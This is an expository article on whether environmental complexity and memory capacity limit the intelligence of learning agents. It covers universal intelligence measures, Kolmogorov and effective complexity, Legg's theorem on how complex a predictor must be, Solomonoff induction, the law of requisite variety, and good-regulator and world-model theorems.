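# Can environmental complexity and memory limit the intelligence of learning agents?

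## What it would mean for an environment or a memory to limit intelligence

Learning agents, which include animals, people and many computer programs, improve by acting on their surroundings, observing what follows and keeping some of what they find. Researchers in several fields, including reinforcement learning, information theory and evolutionary biology, have long asked how far such improvement can go. The two obvious candidates for a limit are the environment and memory. Once an agent has mastered everything around it that bears on success, it has nothing left to learn there. An agent can also hold only so many bits, and the world may contain more. Whether the environment or memory limits intelligence depends on what "intelligence", "complexity" and "memory" mean, and each word has several meanings that are not equivalent even in very simple cases.

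### The loop and the score

In the usual model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats both as Turing machines (idealised computers), each with a work tape that the other cannot read. The agent's tape holds its internal state. Everything else, including opponents and teachers, belongs to the environment. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove, but Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, treat it as part of the environment for convenience. Only the agent has to learn, and Hutter remarks that this does not prevent it from becoming more intelligent than its environment, so the environment's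 own intelligence does not limit the agent's.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal. Their informal version is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, develop at length, is a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

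Here π is the agent, any rule that turns the history so far into a next action or into probabilities for one. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment whose rule a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. A coin toss qualifies because a program can describe its probabilities, even though no program can predict the outcomes. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

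Some such weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. When simple environments get more weight, agents that follow Occam's razor score higher on average.

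*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet performance in those with a K of 100 or less almost entirely determines an agent's score. This objection holds for any single environment with a K above 100, since its weight is less than 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). But many such environments can together carry much more weight. For example, there are 2^1000 possible quizzes with 1,000 fixed yes-or-no answers. Each quiz needs about 1,000 bits for its answers plus some number c for the program that runs it, so each weighs about 2^(−1000−c). Together they weigh about 2^(−c), as much as one environment that takes only c bits to describe. An agent that can learn any answer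 sheet therefore gains a noticeable amount in its score, while one that happens to know a single sheet gains practically nothing. So the objection seems too strong as stated, and the measure does leave room for memory to matter.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence sets no limit on memory. They deliberately leave resources out, so a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. The intelligence score has a maximum, but the agent that reaches it is incomputable. To study the effect of memory, we have to compare the best score among agents with M bits of storage with the best score of any agent, and see whether the gap closes as M grows.

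### Three measures of information

K applies to any string of symbols as well as to environments. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny K, because a short program can print it with a loop. A long irregular string has a K close to its own length. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Legg and Hutter concede that this constant can still change which of two agents scores higher. K is also incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the whole score computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

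The Shannon entropy of a source depends only on the probabilities of the messages it might send, regardless of what they contain. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible messages, weighted by probability, where p is the probability of each. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is a whole library with an enormous Kolmogorov complexity K.

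Both quantities are high for coin tosses, which have no structure to learn. To deal with this, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, which splits the information in a string into regularities and accidents and counts only the regularities. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it using probability distributions that explain the string. A distribution qualifies if the string is a typical product of it and if its description length plus its entropy is close to the string's K. The effective complexity is the description length of the simplest qualifying distribution. For a record of coin tosses, that distribution is "all strings of this length, equally likely", which takes one line to write down, so the record is effectively simple. A string of zeros is effectively simple too, and high values occur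 only somewhere between order and disorder. *Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd admitted that the observer decides what counts as a regularity.

### What makes an environment complex

A complex environment may mean one with many states, that is, many different situations that can arise. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, notes that researchers have often used the size of a maze or state space as a stand-in for difficulty. Size is a poor measure of difficulty because a corridor with a million identical rooms has a million states but can be described in a sentence.

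That sentence is closer to the environment's description length, K(μ). Description length can also mislead, as Legg and Hutter explain. An environment may have complex relations between actions and observations but always give the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Its description is long, yet an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

A limit on agents depends on the demanded complexity, the part of the environment's structure that an agent must capture to do well. Hernández-Orallo defines this exactly as the K of the simplest policy (rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest possible reward. He uses the policy rather than the list of actions because the list can be complex even when the rule is simple. If a world emits incompressible symbols and rewards the agent for copying each one, the list of correct actions is as complex as the symbols, but the policy is "copy".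 He also proves that the simplest best policy is at most as complex as the environment, plus a constant and the few bits that state how long the episode lasts. A program given a description of the environment can find such a policy by simulating every possible way of acting and picking the best. The environment can be much more complex than the policy, however, as the world of constant reward shows. This single measure may also leave out how well simpler policies do. In his illustration, the best reward first appears at a policy complexity of 30, while policies at 14 do almost as well.

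The proof assumes unlimited computing time, but an environment can also be complex in the sense that acting well in it takes a lot of computation. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program with enough time could derive perfect play from them, but no real player has that time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It received no human games, and both the rules and the learning procedure are short, yet training produced large models with superhuman play. They define "epiplexity" as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data (program plus remaining surprises) among programs that run within a fixed time. On this account, an observer with limited computing power can find more structure in data than the process that generated it contained.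 A short set of rules guarantees that a short perfect policy exists, but an agent with limited computing time may still need a long one.

### Where an agent keeps what it knows

"Memory" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean starting information or memory capacity. Starting information is what the agent has before it learns anything, such as a genome or a program's source code. In Hutter's model the work tapes start empty, so any starting information must be in the agent's program. Memory capacity is the number of bits the agent can hold in its internal state, including learned parameters. A small program with a huge blank tape has little starting information but a large memory capacity. Neither quantity determines how fast the agent can compute, so Hutter's computable agent AIXItl has separate limits for program length, l, and computing time, t. It outperforms every other agent within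 those limits, but its computing time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l.

Agents can also store information outside themselves, in notebooks, marked trails or the memories of other agents. Legg and Hutter describe a toy world in which the agent can go up or down, observes nothing, and earns a reward each time its action differs from the one before. One bit of memory is enough for a perfect score, which an agent whose choices ignore its last action cannot get. If we add a lever that stays in plain view where the agent last put it, the agent no longer needs the internal bit. In the formal model the lever is part of the environment, so the agent's memory capacity is still zero, even though the lever stores its last action. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object more generally that the model assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment and leaves out the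 processes that create it. The definitions still hold, but the objection means that a limit on internal memory does not limit what an agent with a notebook can do, unless reading and writing are slow or the notebook is small.

### Three small worlds

In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty, a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Four bits are enough to name a square, so a table with the best reply to every position takes fewer than 79,000 bits, just under 10 kilobytes. Against an opponent who never errs, an agent with this table always draws. That is the best result available, so more memory would not help. An agent could instead search the possible sequences of remaining moves at each turn, of which there are at most 9! = 362,880. This takes far less memory but far more time. If the opponent makes mistakes in a pattern, however, a record of past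 games can turn draws into wins.

The next world is a quiz of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were fixed once by coin tosses. The questions recur in random order, and the agent sees the right answer after each reply. The answers have no pattern to find. There are 2^1000 possible answer sheets, and programs of 990 bits or fewer are too few to produce more than a small fraction of them. By the counting bound that Finzi and colleagues set out, fewer than one sheet in 1,024 can be shortened by even 10 bits. Perfect recall therefore takes about 1,000 bits of memory. An agent with 500 bits can memorise half the answers and guess the rest, getting about 750 right on average, and a more efficient lossy code would do better.

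The last case is pure noise. The environment tosses a fair coin in every cycle and rewards the agent for guessing the result. The entropy is 1 bit per toss, the most a coin can have, and a record of a million tosses has a K of about a million bits. But any guess is right half the time, whether the agent has no memory or remembers every toss.

| World | Number of states | Description length | Demanded complexity | Computing time for good play |
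|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, perfect opponent | at most 19,683 | short | short if the agent searches; up to 79,000 bits as a plain table | up to 362,880 lines of play, or one look at the table |
| Quiz with 1,000 random answers | 1,000 questions | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | one look at the table |
| Fresh coin tosses | one | very short | practically none | none |

The quiz and the coin show why none of the standard measures can substitute for demanded complexity. The answer sheet and a record of 1,000 tosses could be the same string, in which case they would have the same K and the same near-zero effective complexity. Yet an agent needs to store all 1,000 bits in the quiz and none in the coin game, because the quiz repeats its questions, while past tosses don't help predict future ones. What an agent needs to store depends on which past events are relevant to future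 reward, and no measure of the string alone includes that information.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of intelligence that an agent, or a process that improves agents, cannot pass. The small worlds contain three ceilings, each with a different cause.

The agent may be unable to represent what good performance requires. The agent with 500 bits in the quiz has this problem, because a better policy exists but does not fit in its memory. A theorem of this kind holds for sequence prediction. Roughly, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. A shortage of computing time can cause the same problem, since an agent with no time to search must already have the results of the search in memory.

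An environment can also limit intelligence by demanding no more than the agent already has. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't get any better at the game, and someone betting on a fair coin has no room to improve from the first toss. This limit is specific to the environment, so we can't infer from it what the same agent could learn in another.

The remaining possibility is that better agents exist and would fit in the available memory, but the search does not find them. Suppose the quiz gave a reward only for a perfect answer sheet. An agent with 1,000 bits to spare would have to try about 2^999 sheets on average to find the right one. If the quiz reported the number of correct answers instead, the agent could flip one answer at a time, keep each change that raised the count, and finish in about 1,000 trials. Only the feedback differs between the two versions. Researchers in evolutionary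 computation call the first version a needle in a haystack. Hernández-Orallo lists it alongside landscapes with many local peaks and promising routes that lead nowhere.

All three causes produce the same symptom, a score that has stopped rising. An observer cannot identify the cause from the score alone, but can sometimes do so by changing something and seeing whether the score rises. Extra memory helps the agent with 500 bits. It does not help the perfect player of noughts and crosses, who needs a different game, or the agent stuck on the all-or-nothing quiz, who would do even worse on a harder quiz. One cause can also mask another. If an agent with 500 bits faced the all-or-nothing quiz, a larger memory would not visibly help until somebody also changed the feedback.

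## How complex a predictor must be

Sequence prediction is the simplest setting in which an agent may be unable to represent what good performance requires. The agent guesses each bit of a sequence before seeing it, and its guesses don't affect later bits. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about as complex as the most complex of those sequences.

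His definitions put few limits on the predictor. A predictor is any program that reads a finite string of bits and always returns a 0 or a 1 as its guess at the next bit. It has learned a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any number of mistakes before then, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last one. It has unlimited computing time, storage and data. Each sequence is infinite and computable, meaning that some program writes it out bit by bit. The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest such program. K depends slightly on the programming language, so the results hold only up to a fixed number of bits, c.

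### Sequences and the programs that learn them

Every computable sequence has a predictor about as complex as itself. The predictor stores the shortest program that writes the sequence. It counts the n bits it has seen, runs the stored program until that program has written n + 1 bits, and returns the last of them. The counting instructions add only a few bits to the predictor's length. This predictor never makes a mistake, but it doesn't learn anything, because its source code contained a program for the whole sequence from the start.

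A predictor can also be far simpler than the sequence it learns. For example, a random string of a million bits followed by endless zeros has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, since any program that outputs the sequence must contain the string in some form. But a program that always guesses 0 gets about half of the string wrong and every later bit right. The same program works for a random string of any finite length, so there is no limit to the complexity of the sequences it can learn.

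The hard part of that example ends, but Legg points out that a single short program can also learn arbitrary repeating strings. Suppose a block of a million random bits repeats forever. The program finds the shortest block whose repetition fits everything so far and guesses that block's next bit. Every shorter candidate eventually fails, so the program settles on the true block. The sequence itself never becomes simple, because the random block keeps coming back. Legg therefore introduces a second measure, the complexity needed to predict a sequence, defined as the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. This stays small for repeating blocks of any length.

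### The sequence on which a predictor is always wrong

Short programs can learn some very complex sequences, but no single program can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor p, a diagonal argument constructs a computable sequence whose every bit p predicts wrongly. The first bit is the opposite of what p predicts before it has seen any bits, and each later bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits so far. The sequence is computable because p always outputs a prediction. A program that generates it needs only a copy of p and a loop that feeds the bits back to p and flips each prediction. The loop is the same for every predictor, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c for some constant c.

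This is easy to do by hand for a predictor that repeats the last bit it saw and starts by guessing 0.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence. A predictor that repeats the bit from two places back, with 0 for its first two guesses, learns this sequence and every constant one. Its diagonal sequence is 11001100…. Repeating the bit from four places back learns that sequence too, but fails on 1111000011110000…. In general, a predictor that repeats the bit from k places back learns every sequence with a repeating block of k bits, but is always wrong about the sequence that alternates k ones with k zeros. Describing either the predictor or the sequence takes little more than stating k, so the two grow more complex together.

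Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not help, because the loop can compute the probabilities and choose the bit that the predictor rates less likely. Leshem (2026) proves in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* that for every computable predictor that gives probabilities, there is a computable sequence on which its expected error rate is at least one third, while another computable predictor makes no mistakes. The bound is one third rather than one half because the loop can only approximate the probabilities, and Leshem allows an error of 1/6. Allowing a smaller error would bring the bound arbitrarily close to one half.

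Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces Legg's argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Putnam wanted an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can do both.

### The lower bound, and a predictor that nearly meets it

Legg's main theorem now follows. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the diagonal sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c. If the loop takes 200 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must have a complexity above 9,800.

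Roughly n bits are also enough. Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits and predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the bits seen so far. Some programs stall and never write another bit, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow, so the predictor cannot wait for them all. It therefore contains a number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on writing for ever. At each step it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have written far enough to include the next bit, and then uses one that matches. Early on, these h programs may include some that will stall later, so the predictor can make mistakes. Eventually only the programs that never stall can get that far. They write finitely many different sequences, so a long enough opening identifies the right one.

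There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so storing h takes at most n + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000 this comes to about 1,021 bits plus a constant, so the lower bound is almost exact. These bits encode a single number rather than a library of patterns, and no algorithm can compute that number for every n. If one could, a predictor would need to store only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and this would contradict the theorem.

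### Program length, working memory and time

K(p) measures the complexity of the predictor's program before it has seen any data, so the theorem bounds the information the predictor starts with, not its memory capacity. The predictor for repeating blocks is a short program, but it has to keep a million bits on its tape to reproduce a million-bit block. Once it has learned the block, the program and the tape together are about as complex as the block. A simple learner can therefore become complex by storing what it observes, but the theorem shows that this is not enough to predict some sequences. For these, the predictor's extra complexity must be information that, as Legg notes, nobody can learn just by observing the sequence.

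Legg remarks that similar results hold for computing time, storage space and other resources. The proof only requires that flipping a bit take few resources, so that generating the diagonal sequence takes hardly more than running the predictor. An agent that can learn every sequence a machine with M bits of storage can produce therefore needs about M bits of storage itself. This version bears more directly on memory than the original theorem, though it too concerns learning all the sequences such a machine could produce.

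The results also apply to agents that act. Legg argues that prediction is central to reinforcement learning because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. In the most direct case, the environment rewards the agent for each correct guess of the next bit. An agent that can learn to guess perfectly in every such environment of complexity up to n is a predictor in Legg's sense, so the theorem applies to it.

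### From the theorem to a ceiling

The theorem is weaker than it looks as an argument for a ceiling on real agents, because it covers only predictors that learn every sequence up to complexity n. A predictor that learns all but one of them does not count, yet that one failure might barely lower its score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The theorem guarantees only that a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence of complexity at most 1,000 + c, and the measure could give that sequence a weight as small as 2^(−1000−c). The sequence may also never occur in the real world.

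Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence in a very large subset, however high the sequence's K. The subset contains every sequence for which some program writes the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all n from some point on. After n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and keeps those whose output matches the bits so far and includes a next bit. It then predicts the next bit given by the first of these programs in a fixed order. As n grows, the predictor eventually runs a correct program for long enough, and it drops the wrong programs ahead of that one when they make mistakes.

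The limit of 2^n steps is lenient. For the hundredth bit it allows more than 10^30 steps, which would take a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second about 40,000 years. Legg adds that a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2^(2^n), would also work. Sequences that demand complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute. If the processes that produce an agent's observations use a roughly steady amount of computation per observation, the theorem does not rule out a short program that learns to predict them.

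But nobody could run this short program either. At the hundredth bit it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or roughly 10^60 steps in all. An agent with realistic computing time might still need a long program, and the theorem doesn't show how long. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors and asking how quickly a predictor learns, which he expects to be a much harder problem.

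Leshem gets a positive result by restricting the forecasters his predictor must match instead of the sequences it must predict. He considers primitive-recursive forecasters, which are programs that always finish because the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The class includes finite-state predictors and a common method from text compression that predicts from recent context. Leshem constructs a single computable predictor that, on any sequence, does about as well in the long run as any of these forecasters. Its extra errors may keep growing, but more slowly than the length of the sequence, so its extra error rate shrinks towards zero. The predictor admits forecasters one by one from a list, gives forecaster number e (counting from zero) a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), and shifts weight towards those that have done well. The same program works however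 complex the best forecaster is, although a forecaster a million places down the list joins late, with a starting weight of about one in a trillion. The combined predictor cannot itself be primitive recursive. If it were, the class would include a forecaster that predicts the combined predictor's diagonal sequence, which is constructed to contradict its predictions. Leshem notes that the construction also works for classes of forecasters with fixed limits on time or memory, but the guarantee then covers only the chosen class.

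The diagonal sequence would also be odd to find in nature. To produce each bit, a process has to compute what this particular predictor will guess and then do the opposite. The weather does not depend on the forecast in this way, but an opponent in a game might. The opponent would also need a lot of computing power, because Legg's short predictor learns any sequence that stays within 2^n steps. To keep it making mistakes for ever, the opponent would have to exceed that limit again and again.

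Legg proves that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He imagines a larger predictor that runs all the valid predictors shorter than n bits and follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then takes the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the larger predictor's guess. The predictor being followed is wrong on every bit, so all the shorter predictors eventually make infinitely many mistakes. The program that generates this sequence has to compute the guesses of all of them, so it is best understood as an extremely powerful opponent. The theorem therefore seems to be weak evidence of a limit on intelligence in worlds without such an opponent.

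### Why Solomonoff induction escapes

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that takes only a few lines to define and learns every computable sequence, which appears to contradict Legg's theorem. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis about the data and gives a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L). It discards programs whose output contradicts the observed bits and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that the method favours structured problems instead of assuming that all problems are equally likely. It can therefore be so general despite the "no free lunch" theorems, which average performance uniformly over all possible problems.

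The method makes at most K mistakes on a sequence, so a sequence with a K of 1,000 causes at most 1,000 mistakes, ever. The proof starts from the probability that the vote gives the whole sequence. This is at least 2^(−K), since the shortest program that writes the sequence has that weight. It is also the product of the probabilities that the method gives to each actual bit. When the method makes a mistake, it has given the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which cuts the product by at least half. That can happen at most K times before the product would fall below 2^(−K). Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) give a more general version for data with random elements in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*. In that version, the learner's total error never exceeds the number of bits that a teacher would need to describe the true source of the data.

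Legg's theorem covers only predictors that are programs, so it does not apply to Solomonoff induction, which is not computable. No program can carry out the vote exactly, because no program can determine which hypotheses will stall. Sterkenburg explains that in Leonid Levin's rigorous version, which allows hypotheses to stall, a computer can approximate the probability of any string with estimates that never decrease. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can move up or down. They converge, but nobody can tell how close they are to the true value at any given moment. Using the method therefore means stopping the computation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence.

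An approximation can also be very close to the ideal method on average and still predict a particular sequence badly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers approximations whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) is at most η. On a sequence of complexity K, the error of such an approximation can be of the order of η × 2^K, which grows exponentially with K. The paper's first example is an incompressible string of n bits followed by endless zeros, a kind of sequence that a program can learn by always guessing 0. The ideal method gives the n-bit string a probability of at most 2^(−n), so an approximation can make very bad predictions after that string with hardly any effect on the average divergence. The exponential error is the worst case over all approximations with the same limit η, and a particular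 one may do much better.

### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

Legg also claims, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that beyond some value of n, nobody can prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. The argument uses a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs. A program can go through all possible proofs in the system until it finds one that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program contains the axioms, some fixed code and the number n, so its length is a constant plus a term of order log n. Any predictor it printed would have a complexity no greater than that. But by the main theorem, the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. For large n these cannot both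 be true, so the search never succeeds.

Legg estimates that n has to exceed only about 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. He assumes only that the system is consistent, but the proof also requires that it prove no false statements of this kind. He modelled the argument on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises that theorem, no formal system can prove that K(x) is at least c once c is large enough.

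Legg concludes that mathematics cannot find these powerful predictors, and he expects work on very general prediction to become mainly experimental. The first conclusion is stronger than his proof supports. For n = 2,000, his construction yields a list of fewer than 2^2001 candidate programs, one for each possible value of h. Mathematicians can prove that one of them learns every sequence up to that complexity, but if the threshold is near 1,000, they cannot prove which one. They can also prove weaker guarantees. Legg proved that his short predictor learns every sequence computable within 2^n steps, and Leshem proved that his predictor keeps up with every primitive-recursive forecaster. It may therefore still be possible to prove that a predictor works in a restricted kind of world.

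## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

Legg's theorem is about agents that only predict. An agent that acts may succeed without predicting much. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to prove what a successful agent must contain. The earliest result concerns only the number of possible responses the agent has, while a theorem from 2025 shows how to reconstruct the workings of the environment from the agent's choices.

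### The law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on control in machines and living things. In his setup, a regulator detects a disturbance and selects a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. For example, cold weather might lower the temperature of a room that would otherwise be at 20 °C, and the regulator can switch on a heater that adds 5 °C.

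| Drop caused by the weather | Room with heater off | Room with heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C |
| 15 °C | 5 °C | 10 °C |

No temperature appears twice in the same column. Any one temperature can therefore result from at most two of the four drops, one with the heater off and one with it on, so the regulator cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than two. It achieves two by switching the heater on for drops of 5 and 15 degrees, which leaves the room at 20 or 10 °C. In general, a regulator with R responses to D disturbances leaves at least D/R outcomes. A heater with four settings could hold the room at 20 °C after any of the four drops.

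The entropy form of the law also takes into account how often each disturbance occurs:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

The heater setting depends only on the drop, so knowing the setting removes at most H(response) bits of uncertainty about the drop. For a given setting, each drop produces a different temperature, so the remaining uncertainty about the drop carries over to the temperature. If the four drops are equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits, and the heater can remove at most 1, leaving at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the temperature. But if the weather causes no drop 97% of the time and each of the other three drops has a probability of 1%, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, and the law hardly restricts the regulator.

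Disturbances count only if they affect the outcome. If the table also distinguished clear skies from cloudy ones, it would have eight rows, but each temperature would appear twice in a column and the minimum would still be two temperatures. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article by the Principia Cybernetica project, also subtracts a term for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Walls thick enough to prevent drops of more than 5 degrees would remove 1 bit here, and the simple heater could then hold the room at exactly 20 °C.

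The law sets only a weak limit on memory. A machine cannot give more distinct responses than it has internal states, but 20 bits are enough for a million states. Having enough responses also doesn't guarantee control. A heater that switches on and off at random has one bit of variety but doesn't regulate the temperature. The law covers only the number of responses, not the information about which response suits which disturbance, and this information may take far more memory. The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić has nonetheless applied the law to the brain.

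### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Other authors have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), but they disagree about whether it proves the claim in its title.

John Wentworth (2021) reconstructs the argument in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. It assumes that the regulator sees the exact state of the system, and that the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. A regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state is not optimal, because it could reduce the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single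 outcome in each state. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has one response for each state, so its response is a function of the state. They call this function a model.

This is much weaker than the title. Wentworth points out that a regulator that just copies the state to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that even a regulator that gives the same response in every state could count. Since the regulator sees the state directly, it doesn't have to work anything out. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

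Low entropy also does not guarantee good results. If the four drops in the heating example are equally likely, the regulator with the lowest entropy leaves the heater off when the weather lowers the temperature by 10 degrees. The heater could have brought the room to 15 °C, but leaving it off keeps the room at 10 °C, which matches the temperature on the coldest days and so lowers the entropy.

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say these agents suggest that the 1970 result does not generalise easily. They prove a different version, showing that an outside observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model of its environment. But because this model depends on the observer's interpretation, it does not seem to set a minimum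 on the agent's memory.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator only some data about the system instead of its exact state, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The best response then depends only on the posterior, which is the probability of each possible state given the data. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded the data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also extends the theorem to incomplete knowledge and noisy outcomes. But a regulator that behaves as if it used a model may not contain one, because it could be a table that maps data directly to responses.

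To show that the regulator must contain a model, Wentworth has it receive information in two rounds. It first sees some data and stores a summary, and only later learns which task it faces. He assumes the tasks vary enough that for any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best responses. The summary must then differ whenever the posterior differs, or the regulator would sometimes respond wrongly. If the regulator also stores as little information as possible, the summary will be the same whenever the posterior is the same, so the two correspond one to one.

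For example, suppose an agent sees 100 tosses of a coin and must later bet on the next toss. It starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, so only the number of heads matters. If the bet is always at even odds, the agent needs just one bit, to remember which side came up more often. If the bet could be at any odds, it has to distinguish all 101 possible numbers of heads, which takes 7 bits. The wider range of bets requires more memory, but still less than the 100 bits needed to record every toss in order.

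The original theorem did not link tasks to memory in this way. The repaired version does, but it requires a perfectly optimal agent with the smallest possible summary. An agent with spare memory could keep the whole record. The summary also describes the state of the system, while the kind of world model that matters for planning predicts how the environment will respond to actions.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

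The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Richens and colleagues tested whether this approach could produce a general agent without a world model. Researchers now use "world model" for anything from a video generator to knowledge implicit in a policy, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known maximum error.

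The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability that does not depend on earlier states or actions, which makes the environment a Markov process. The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Mathematicians call such a process communicating.

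A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two lists and a depth of 3.

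For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. This limits the agent's relative regret but does not require it to be optimal. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained, except that it does not choose at random.

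The agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, and an investigator who does not know this gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If the agent moves left first, the door must then open at most k times in 20 pushes. If it moves right first, the door must open more than k times. The agent cannot influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is pick the more likely option. The door opens at most 5 times with probability 42% and at most 6 times with probability 61%, so as the investigator raises k, an optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 6. Dividing 6 by 20 gives the correct probability of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 has more freedom, but it must still switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

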